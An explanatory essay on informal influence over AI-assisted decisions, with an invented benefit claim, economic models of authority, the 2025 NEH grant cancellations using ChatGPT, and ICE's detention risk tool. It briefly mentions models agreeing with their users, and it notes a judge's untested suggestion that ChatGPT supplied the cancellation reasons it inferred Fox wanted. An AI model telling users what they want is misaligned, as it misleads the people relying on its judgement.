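# Limiting informal influence over AI-assisted decisions: criteria, records, challenge rights and escalation audits

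## What informal influence over an AI-assisted decision is

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system contributes a score, summary, draft or recommendation, but a person or body is formally responsible for the decision. Welfare agencies, employers and grant-making bodies all make such decisions. Their rules normally name who decides, but other people can still affect the result, such as the analyst who words the instructions to the system, the engineer who sets the cut-off score, or the manager who makes a remark to the person about to sign. Informal influence is an effect that someone has on a decision outside the roles, criteria and channels that the rules provide. It existed in offices long before software did, but an AI system adds new places to exert it. Some of these, such as a line in a configuration file, are far from where the decision seems to be made.

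### One claim through the decision chain

In an invented case, Mr Halloran, a 58-year-old roofer with a ruined shoulder, claims a disability benefit from a regional agency. The agency uses a language model, software that generates text from written instructions, to summarise each file, score the claimant's capacity for work from 0 to 100 and draft a letter. Eight steps lead from the law to the final answer he receives, and the earliest happen well before he fills in a form.

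Somebody first has to decide what the software will estimate. By statute, the benefit goes to people who cannot do suitable work. Formal authority, meaning the right under law or an organisation's rules to make a decision, lies here with the legislature and, below it, the agency's director. But a project team of agency staff and the vendor's consultants chooses to estimate how likely a claimant is to return to any paid job within a year, which is not quite the statute's test. Choosing what to predict takes value judgements as well as technique. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes this step more generally, with need turned into a predicted cost and opportunity into an eligibility threshold before anyone makes a final decision.

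A decision criterion is a stated standard for deciding cases. It may be in a prompt, a threshold or a model setting as easily as in a policy manual. For example, the head of policy, who has the right to set the criterion, might approve a rule that a score of 60 or more leads to a recommended refusal. The engineer who enters the threshold could enter a different number, and a finance officer could get it changed by asking the engineer whether 55 would "still be defensible".

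The head of operations formally chooses the data by approving a list of sources. But the contractor who builds the data feed leaves out scanned documents because the text recognition keeps failing, so the feed omits the scan Mr Halloran's surgeon sent.

The fourth step is the prompt, the written instruction to the model. The service manager owns the approved wording, but an analyst has the password and can edit it. The model produces a score of 62, a half-page summary and a draft refusal. It has no formal authority. Under the contract, the agency approves each version of the model, though the vendor has the technical ability to swap versions overnight.

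A caseworker now reviews the output. She has the right to depart from the recommendation (an override) and to send a doubtful case up the escalation path, the prescribed route to someone with more authority. Her team leader expects forty files a day from her, which strongly affects whether she looks for the surgeon's letter. A decision officer then formally approves the decision (sign-off), and may or may not judge the case while doing so. Whoever writes the covering note can affect what the officer approves. Mr Halloran can appeal to a tribunal with the power to reverse the refusal. The clerk who assembles the papers for the tribunal can make his case look stronger or weaker than it is.

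Roughly ten people with no right to decide this claim could have changed its result. The system's log, an automatic trace of what the system received, did and returned, would contain the prompt and the 62 but not the finance officer's question to the engineer. That question is an off-channel communication, which is an exchange about a decision in a place that the record does not capture. The full decision record would have to include the logs, the human messages, the reasons and every change to the criteria.

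### Formal and real authority

Most of those ten people would have been doing their jobs, which makes it hard to say what, if anything, went wrong. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The gap between them comes from differences in information. A superior can always overturn a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows much less than he does and they want roughly similar things, she is likely to get a better result by approving it, so she does.

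A manager who checks one draft in ten and approves the rest unread has all the formal authority, but she leaves the other nine outcomes to the drafter.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows why a sensible person might do this. A principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look alike at the start. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and a higher probability costs either of them more effort. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. Her expected payoff is therefore

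*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For the manager who reads one draft in ten, with a drafter who always knows the file, that comes to 0.9. Suppose *α* is 0.8. Before counting her effort she gets 0.1*B* + 0.72*B*, or 82 per cent of what she would get by studying every file herself. Reading the other nine might well not be worth her time.

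By the same formula, the value of a little more checking is (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.8 and a fully informed drafter, this is 0.2*B*. If the drafts improve until *α* reaches 0.95, it drops to 0.05*B*, and the manager has a quarter as much reason to read them as before. So the better AI drafts usually are, the less scrutiny they get, and the more real authority goes to anyone who can alter them.

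Overload and hurry also shift real authority towards whoever drafts the proposal. Each extra check takes more effort for a superior with more subordinates. If she can start investigating only after a proposal arrives, a shorter deadline makes her investigation more cursory and makes her more likely to rubber-stamp the proposal. Mr Halloran's team leader can therefore shift real authority towards the drafter just by raising the daily quota, without changing anyone's formal powers.

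Aghion and Tirole see some informal influence as useful, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put in less effort. In their model, the best-run firm deliberately keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded. The model also suggests a risk in strengthening the person who signs. When interests diverge enough, subordinates withhold early information that a superior could use to overrule them, and they would share more if the decision were their own.

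The model is theoretical, and its agent is someone who wants things and works to get them. Software fits that description poorly, so in Mr Halloran's case "the drafter" is better read as the people who choose the AI model, the prompt and the data.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes authority, which is permission to commit an organisation, from accountability, which is an obligation to explain oneself to a body that can ask questions and pass judgement. A person can be accountable for a process she has no power to change, and the manager in the example is accountable for ten decisions although she has judged only one.

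### Why organisations restrict attempts to influence decision-makers

People who want something from a decision try to sway whoever has real authority over it. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, study the time, effort and ingenuity that members of an organisation put into swaying its decision-makers, which they call influence activities. They argue that the information a decision-maker needs is often available only to people with a personal stake in the answer, who therefore have a reason to slant what they report. The organisation then makes worse decisions and loses hours that its members could have spent on productive work. It may also benefit, because what these people report is sometimes true and useful.

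Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argue that an organisation cannot credibly promise that its decision-makers will ignore all lobbying. Once lobbying has turned up a relevant fact, the organisation is better off using it, and everyone can foresee this. In their example, a firm would like to commit itself to promoting its most productive worker, but when the time comes to promote someone, it prefers the candidate with the best training and credentials. The staff know this, so they improve their credentials at the expense of their work.

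The 1988 article sets out three remedies. An organisation can limit access to decision-makers and participation in decisions, change its criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or pay people to direct their effort where it wants it. On this analysis, an efficient organisation uses pay only as a last resort. The later chapter adds that people have less to fight over when an organisation fixes a rule well before anyone can tell whom it will favour, provided that the rule is slow and difficult to change afterwards. A prompt that an analyst can edit in a minute does not meet that condition.

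Restrictions also have drawbacks, which Milgrom and Roberts count among the costs of influence. If the agency bars caseworkers from talking to decision officers, it stops the hints, but the caseworker who noticed that the surgeon's letter was missing can't tell them either.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, suggests that tight limits are worth their drawbacks for decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. An individual benefit claim seems to fit this description almost perfectly, because Mr Halloran's livelihood depends on it and it barely affects the agency's budget. The choice of which AI system to buy fits less well, since the agency itself has a lot at stake and needs what its staff know. However, this argument is about efficiency inside organisations and does not cover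 a claimant's right to fair treatment, which needs a separate defence.

### The definition and its boundaries

Under the definition given at the start, informal influence meets three conditions. First, it changes the decision; an attempt that doesn't is only an influence activity. Second, someone exerts it, either by acting or by knowingly failing to act. Third, it departs from the roles, criteria or channels set out in the rules, and one such departure is enough. For example, a head of policy who is authorised to set the threshold still exerts informal influence if she changes it in a phone call when the rules require a published notice.

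The definition covers effects that nobody authorised, whatever the intent or result. An analyst who quietly repairs an unfair prompt may improve every later decision, but the influence is still informal. The test also depends heavily on how well an organisation has written its rules. If the rules don't specify who may edit a prompt, a lot of ordinary help counts as informal influence. An organisation can also remove the problem on paper by adopting a rule that the director may alter any setting at any time. The definition does not cover whether authorised effects are fair.

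Several neighbouring things are easy to confuse with it.

Authorised advice comes from someone whom the rules invite to give it, through a channel the rules provide, as when the agency's medical adviser writes an opinion for the file. An adviser can have an interest in the outcome and still be authorised. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire study of twelve decision-makers, includes the answers of a senator who relies on interest groups to understand the issues, checks their claims independently and asks each group who disagrees with it. The legislature's lobbying rules determine whether the groups' advice is authorised, however careful the senator is.

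Lawful discretion is the choice that rules leave to the decision-maker. Two decision officers may weigh the same surgeon's letter differently without anyone having influenced either of them. Aghion and Tirole make a related distinction between a superior who knows the case and lets a subordinate's choice stand and one who approves it because she knows nothing about the case, though the two approvals look the same on paper.

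Statistical bias is a systematic tilt in a system's results that comes from its data or method. If the model overrates the working capacity of manual labourers because of the cases in its training data, no one has exerted informal influence unless a person finds the tilt and keeps quiet because it suits the budget.

Bribery is also outside the rules, but it works by payment or favour, and criminal law already covers it. Milgrom and Roberts distinguish bribery from influence because influence costs arise even when the person in charge is honest and intelligent. Replacing corrupt officials with honest ones would therefore not prevent informal influence such as the finance officer's question.

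The model's output can also influence its user. A fluent draft refusal may sway a tired caseworker even if nobody intended it to. If someone worded the prompt to make refusals persuasive, the draft carries that person's influence; otherwise, its effect on the caseworker is a hazard of the tool.

Hill describes another case that can look like influence even when nobody has exerted any. A surgeon writes that Mr Halloran could manage light work if an operation succeeds. In a summary, this becomes light work after surgery, and in the covering note it becomes "fit for light work". Hill calls this loss of conditions and doubts between analysis and approval "qualification attrition", and argues that it can happen even when every contributor does a competent job. He offers this as a theory to test and presents no data. If he is right, a missing caveat does not by itself show that someone removed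 it on purpose.

### Three test cases

A supervisor stops by the caseworker's desk and says, "We've been generous with shoulders this month." The supervisor has a proper role in the case and may give guidance, but the criteria don't include how generous decisions have been that month, and a remark at a desk is not the proper way to add a criterion. The remark is informal influence if the caseworker would otherwise have overridden the AI's recommendation. If the supervisor had instead written "surgeon's letter missing, please obtain" in the file, that would have been supervision. The remark's effect is hard to prove because the caseworker herself may not know whether it changed her decision.

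In the second case, the vendor installs a new version of the model without telling the agency. Shoulder injuries now score four points higher, so Mr Halloran goes from 58 to 62, across the threshold, although no one at the vendor has heard of him. Whether this is informal influence depends on the contract. If the contract requires notice and approval for each new version, the vendor has acted outside the channel and the effect is informal influence, whether or not the vendor was careless. If the contract allows updates at will, the effect is not informal influence under the definition, because the vendor used a power that the agency had given it, perhaps without realising. Many people will dislike that answer. The remedy in that case is a better contract, since there is no breach to investigate.

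In the third case, an analyst rewords the prompt. The approved text asks for the evidence for and against capacity to work. The analyst finds the summaries long-winded and changes it to ask for the main reasons why the claimant could work. That instruction is a decision criterion because it states what counts, and the right to set it belongs to the service manager. The change is therefore informal influence on every claim that follows. An analyst with written permission to maintain the prompt might be allowed to correct a misspelling but not to drop "and against", so a reviewer can learn very little from the length of an edit.

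### Control by routing and drafting

In all three cases, the decision officer keeps her powers while someone else changes what reaches her. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes the general argument that when approving a polished draft takes far less work than reconstructing the record behind it, control gradually shifts to whoever selects the evidence and writes the draft, even though the formal right to decide stays where it was.

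Niu takes the mechanism from Chinese court history. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said "deer", which made honest reports dangerous. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy carried military orders too slowly, and the eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. The first Ming emperor abolished the chief minister's post in 1380 to keep all power himself. This left the throne with too much paperwork, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and in practice that reply became the decision.

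Each episode has a counterpart in current AI systems. Models that developers train on human ratings tend to agree with their users. Retrieval software, which fetches documents for a model, passes on only the few it ranks highest. A model's draft becomes the default because rejecting it means redoing the work. Niu adds that an official who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame alone, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the system.

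Niu's account goes further than Aghion and Tirole's. Their superior is ignorant because learning takes effort, and with enough effort she would find out. Niu adds that the intermediary also affects what there is to find. If the surgeon's scan never enters the file, the decision officer cannot learn what it shows by studying the file more closely. Niu therefore wants auditors to be able to see what a system left out as well as what it cited.

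Niu uses the historical cases as a template. They illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how often it operates in a modern agency. The argument is also mostly about a technical layer, so it does not establish who, if anyone, benefits. A retrieval system that drops scans has no intentions toward Mr Halloran, so its effect counts as informal influence only if a person set it up that way without authority, or knew what it was doing and let it continue.

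Niu analyses a panel of ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists any incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government has put its services online. The model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a common trend, which leaves 80 country-years. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a chance of a recorded incident about ten percentage points lower (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). That result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model reaches the 5 per cent level, but it can use only the six countries whose outcome changed during the period, or 48 observations. The index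 does not predict the rate of incidents per head.

Niu calls this a plausibility probe, and the evidence supports little more than that. A country with no recorded incident may have had no failures, or it may have had failures that never reached the press, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Niu acknowledges this and points to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where harm built up for years in highly digitised states before the public noticed. These cases show that an absence of reported incidents can be misleading, but not that it usually is. Ten countries are also very few for this kind of statistics, and the UN publishes its index only every second year, so an annual panel has fewer real measurements than rows. The most serious problem is that the variables don't closely match the theory, because the panel contains no measure of who routes documents,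 who drafts them or who signs them. Even a much larger panel built the same way would be little help in determining whether the analyst's prompt decided Mr Halloran's claim.

### Four controls

Criteria stated in advance fix the standard before anyone knows whose case it will decide, so that later changes to a threshold or prompt are visible. Preserved records keep logs, messages, reasons and edits together, so that someone can reconstruct how a decision was made. An independent right to challenge entitles the person affected to a new review by someone who can change the result and does not answer to the people who produced it. An escalation path open to audit lets an outsider check which doubts were raised with a higher authority, what happened to them, and which should have been raised but weren't.

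## A worked case: the 2025 termination of US humanities grants with ChatGPT

Mr Halloran's claim is invented, but a US court has documented a real case in which people without formal authority used an AI system to help decide who would keep public money. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and other bodies received letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and public programmes in history, literature, philosophy and similar subjects. The letters bore the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but two government employees from outside the agency, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had chosen which grants to cancel, partly with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion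 and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony allowed her to trace the influence step by step.

### Who had the right to decide

Congress gave formal authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson. Outside experts and NEH staff first assess each application. The chairperson must then normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, whose 26 other members are private citizens with a record in the field, before deciding. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving NEH official, testified that chairs accept the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. This influence is formal because the statute provides for the advice.

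Cancelling a grant after awarding it was very rare. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cases from about two decades at the agency, and in those the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff began rating every grant since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" on these subjects. A February order told agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit Trump had created within his executive office to cut spending. Fox and Cavanaugh worked for DOGE. The orders let DOGE staff advise agency heads, but neither the orders nor any statute let them cancel an NEH grant.

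### An undefined term in the prompt

Fox and Cavanaugh first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these labels were subjective.

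NEH staff had rated many grants "not applicable", and Fox wanted to find more to cancel among them. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications or the material NEH staff had produced in reviewing them.

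The words "at all" made the test extremely broad. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, giving the reason that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome.

Two projects about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a project that would have held discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans. Its answer was no for one in which veterans and residents of West Texas would have discussed literature about war, and the reason it gave was that the project focused on veterans. ChatGPT's explanations suggest that ethnicity made the difference, but this pair doesn't prove it, because the descriptions differed in other ways too.

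McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them, but nobody tested this. ChatGPT did sometimes answer no, and the wording of the question could by itself explain most of the odd results, since nearly every humanities project has something to do with culture or identity.

The prompt was a decision criterion. Fox had no right to set one, and he never showed the prompt to McDonald, who had the formal authority. Fox then copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. The answers would have looked like a reviewer's reasons to anyone who opened the resulting list.

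### What reached the acting chairman

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He noticed that some of the reasons were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that if a rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

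The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House, the president's executive office or the federal budget office. He called the message a "time pressure tactic".

DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an email address outside the NEH's system. The judge found that McDonald's part was to let them use his name. The version of the letter she reproduces cites the agency's changed priorities, the President's agenda and an executive order on reducing the bureaucracy, and says that exceptional circumstances ruled out the traditional notification process. It does not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not have used it to dispute the reason DOGE had recorded for the cancellation.

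DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. ChatGPT labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and Cavanaugh agreed that a grant with that label could not be on the list to keep. But DOGE also cancelled roughly 400 grants without the label, about ten for each one it spared. As McDonald understood it, the administration wanted "a clean slate" after the Biden years. Many of the grants that ChatGPT labelled might therefore have been cancelled anyway, and for those ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason.

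Fox and Cavanaugh knew much less about the grants than the NEH's staff did, but they controlled the list and the mailing, and they gave McDonald the impression that powerful people stood behind them. DOGE's control is therefore closer to Niu's account of control by routing and drafting than to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority comes from better information.

### How the method came to light

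The American Council of Learned Societies sued on 1 May 2025 with two other scholarly associations. The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, sued on 12 May with seven people who had lost funding. The judge joined the two cases. In July she blocked the government from giving the grant money to anyone else because she found the plaintiffs likely to win their free speech claim. But she held that they had not yet shown they were likely to prove DOGE had exceeded its powers. At that point she had no detailed evidence of DOGE's role and none about ChatGPT. Ten months later, with that evidence, she wrote that the only conclusion the record allowed was that DOGE had made the decisions.

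US courts normally review an agency's decision on its administrative record, the file of everything the decision-makers considered. The government's file for more than 1,400 cancellations contained 27 documents. The first version had only 23, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an online case summary with a copy of the docket. The docket shows that the government added four in mid-December 2025. All of them came from the NEH and none from DOGE. On 18 December the judge ruled that the file did not explain who had selected the grants, or how. Among other things, it lacked a shared spreadsheet that several agencies had edited during the review. She ordered the government to search more widely, including DOGE's files.

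On 16 January 2026 the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. These and the testimony that followed first revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The earlier file seems to have already contained a spreadsheet of finished rationales, because the docket lists one under the same number as a spreadsheet from which McMahon later quotes ChatGPT's answers. Without the prompt, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that software had written the rationales.

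The government also withheld or redacted documents covered by about 400 entries in a privilege log, mostly claiming that they contained legal advice or internal deliberation. Negotiation reduced the dispute to 96 documents. In *Opinion and Order*, McMahon (2026) rejected every remaining claim on 5 February. No lawyer had taken part in 36 of the disputed exchanges. In one of them, the NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis. Delays continued, and on 13 February the judge wrote "Produce the documents now" on a motion.

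Some of the most important facts came from the depositions of four officials, whom lawyers questioned under oath before trial. A complete log of Fox's ChatGPT session would have preserved the prompt, but it could not have shown that McDonald knew nothing about it or that the "pressure from the top" was a bluff.

Other evidence had disappeared. The scholarly associations asked the judge to penalise the government for its officials' use of Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* summarises their filing. McDonald had testified that he set messages to vanish after "a matter of days", and the associations argued that he did so despite anticipating a lawsuit. Cavanaugh had used Signal to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants. The associations also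 relied on the Federal Records Act, which requires officials to preserve work messages from unofficial accounts within 20 days.

The officials described their use of Signal as minor. Fox testified that they used it to coordinate where people were and did the real work by email or on official phones. Cavanaugh said he had first sent his updates from his work email, which kept copies. McDonald had mostly used the app to write to members of the National Council, who had no part in the cancellations.

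The judge criticised the officials' practices but refused to impose penalties. The associations had won without the messages, so losing them had not harmed their case. They also had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit, and under the governing precedent, knowingly using automatic deletion is not enough. These requirements give officials little reason to preserve messages, because deletion has no consequence in the lawsuit if plenty of other evidence survives, and the other side will struggle to show what it has lost if little does.

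### The three grounds of the ruling

The judge decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the material facts. She held that Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants and that an executive order could not do so. The government had weakened its position by telling the Supreme Court in a separate case that DOGE's authority was purely advisory. The judge called McDonald's name "a fig leaf", and held that his signature did not turn DOGE's decision into the NEH's.

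The free-speech ruling depends on NEH grants funding the grantees' speech rather than the government's, since a government may choose its own message and fund only that. Congress set up the NEH to support the independent work of scholars and institutions, who own what they produce, and the agency's standard terms include a disclaimer that the views in that work are not necessarily the NEH's. The judge held that the government could not withdraw such support because it disliked a viewpoint, and she treated DEI as a viewpoint. Whether ChatGPT had labelled a project correctly made no difference, because DOGE had cancelled the grant for the view it thought the project expressed. The judge also found that targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration was a second violation.

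The equal-protection ground concerns classification by race, religion, sex and similar traits. US courts allow the government to classify by race only where this is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Fox's search terms named groups defined by such traits, as did many of ChatGPT's rationales, including one for a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War. Asked why that film counted as DEI, Fox said it was "focused on a singular race". The judge held that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because a project's connection with an ethnic group is not a measure of its merit or evidence that it wastes money. Many of the labels described the subject of a project rather than the person who held the grant, which could become an issue on appeal.

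The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work. The judge rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. The judge held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes.

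The judge's order bars the government from enforcing these cancellations or cancelling the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. It does not forbid agencies to use AI, and the NEH may still manage its grants and cancel them for lawful reasons specific to each one. The judge did not decide the plaintiffs' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, including the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a properly authorised official could rely on a chatbot's 120-character answers when applying a lawful criterion.

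### The government's defence

The government's first argument was that the case was a contract dispute and so belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the United States. This may be its best point on appeal. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that favoured the government in other disputes over cancelled grants, and the Authors Guild's lawyers acknowledged that the orders appeared to rule out their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. McMahon replied that the claims she decided came from the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's powers, not from a contract, and that she was not ordering anyone to pay. She added that the Court of Federal Claims has no power to hear such constitutional claims.

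The government also maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". Some evidence supports this. The NEH's own staff had started looking for grants to end before DOGE arrived, the February order told McDonald to consult DOGE, and he allowed the letters to go out in his name. Someone who agrees with most of a list and gives way on the rest has still made a decision of a kind. The judge thought the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony too heavily for it to create a real dispute. McDonald had written "it's your decision", DOGE had overruled him, and he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not.

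The government argued that a newly elected administration may set its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste, and that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. The judge accepted much of this for future grants. But she objected that Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, while DOGE treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation. She also found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of the grants.

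### Appeal and payment

The government appealed to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A reversal on jurisdiction could undo the judgment without changing the facts about how DOGE chose the grants.

The grantees won the case, but the final judgment does not require the NEH to pay them immediately. The injunction of summer 2025 had stopped the NEH from spending their money elsewhere but expressly left it free not to pay them. On 5 August 2026 the judge ordered that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be held back for the class lawyers' possible fees, rather than the 15 per cent they had requested. She reasoned that every dollar withheld would be unavailable for humanities work, which suggests that she expected the grantees to receive the rest, but her order does not show that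 they had.

### Which controls failed and which worked

No stated criterion governed the cancellations. The executive orders named subjects to look for, but the working test was a question Fox wrote himself, and it kept changing. Wolfson testified that DOGE first seemed to be looking for DEI and later made clear that it would also cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. A published definition would have given McDonald a standard for checking the rationales, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful, because a clearly worded rule can still discriminate.

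There was also no usable escalation path. McDonald sent his objection to Fox, one of the people whose choices he was questioning, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected it. He had no prescribed way to take the disagreement to someone independent of DOGE, who could also have checked whether the pressure from the top existed. The National Council took no part. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that even NEH staff learned of some cancellations only afterwards.

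The records were partly useful. Emails and spreadsheets survived because ordinary office software keeps them, and they included both the prompt and McDonald's concession. But the government left most of them out of its official file, and nobody outside the government could use them until a judge ordered their release.

The independent right to challenge was the control that worked. The judge did not answer to DOGE or the NEH, and she could demand documents, put officials under oath and reverse the result. It helped that the plaintiffs included national associations with thousands of members, and that the judge let the Authors Guild plaintiffs sue on behalf of other grantees, so most recipients did not need their own lawyer. Someone in Mr Halloran's position, with one claim and no association supporting him, would find it much harder to obtain 3,700 documents.

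The litigation was also slow. ChatGPT's role was first disclosed more than nine months after the termination letters, and the final ruling came after thirteen months. One of the plaintiffs, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won $60,000 for a book on a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university. Her grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the judge ruled in her favour a week after it would have ended.

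## Decision criteria stated in advance

A decision criterion can limit informal influence only if people can tell when someone has departed from it. Many instructions to AI systems are too loose for that. For example, Justin Fox never defined DEI when he asked ChatGPT about the humanities grants, so nobody could have shown that ChatGPT misapplied the term.

### Five tests for a criterion

An organisation must fix the criterion before the case arrives, because anyone who chooses it after reading the file can choose the result. The wording must be specific enough for an outsider with the same file to show that someone misapplied it. A named person with the right to set the criterion must answer for it. The organisation must give each version a number and a start date, and keep old versions so that a reviewer can find the text in force on the day of a decision. Everyone bound by the criterion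 must be able to read it. In a benefits agency, that includes the claimant, the caseworker and the decision officer.

These tests don't measure fairness, so a harsh rule can pass all five. But if it does, the people it hurts can at least find out what the rule is and who chose it.

A system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places ahead of every user's message, is a decision criterion just as a threshold is, though less obviously. Suppose the agency handling Mr Halloran's claim had used this one: "Summarise this claim and assess whether the claimant is fit for work." The prompt doesn't specify which work, for how many hours, whose opinion counts or what to do about a missing letter. The model will fill these gaps in every case, in ways that nobody at the agency chose. An analyst who adds "realistically" before "fit" might change hundreds of results without breaking any rule.

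A version that passes the tests could read:

> Version 4 of the capacity assessment applies to claims received from 1 March. Ana Reyes, head of policy, set it, and it is published on the agency's website. List every medical document in the file, with its author and date. Quote each statement about what the claimant can or cannot do, and any condition attached to it. Treat work as suitable only if the claimant could do it for at least 16 hours a week within the limits stated in those documents. If the file refers to a medical document it does not contain, name the document and make no recommendation. Otherwise, recommend refusal only if the score is 60 or more.

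Mr Halloran's adviser could use this text without knowing how the model works. If the summary omits the surgeon's condition that an operation must succeed first, it breaks the instruction to quote conditions. If the system recommends refusal while the surgeon's letter is missing, that is also a breach. The 16-hour line is still a value judgement, but Mr Halloran knows that Ana Reyes made it.

A prompt is in one respect weaker than a rule in a manual, because the model may not follow it. The same prompt can also produce different results on a different model, as when the vendor's update changed Mr Halloran's score from 58 to 62. The version number therefore has to cover the model, the threshold and the data sources as well as the wording. When any of these changes, the agency can rerun a fixed set of old cases to see which results change.

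### The missing "release" recommendation

In 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using software to help its officers decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases. The tool scored each person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public. It could recommend release, release on bond, detention, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017, which left detention as the only outcome the tool could recommend. Judge Alvin Hellerstein recounts these changes in his 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, based on the complaint and data of detainees who sued ICE's New York office.

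ICE changed the scores as well. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union's brief for the detainees, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), the tool had given 14 risk points to people who entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who entered earlier, and one to those whose date of entry was unknown. After June 2017, all three groups appear to have received 14. A total of 10 was enough for a "high risk" rating, so this change alone could give a person that rating.

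In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) measured the nationwide effect by looking for a sudden shift in decisions on 5 June 2017. People whom ICE arrested just before and just after that date should have been similar, so a sudden shift suggests that the change itself was the cause. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool now recommended detention more than nine times in ten. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and when they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

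Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation. ICE also told its field offices about the change in a broadcast email, which tied it to President Trump's orders for stricter enforcement. Some officers may have reacted to the email rather than to the change itself.

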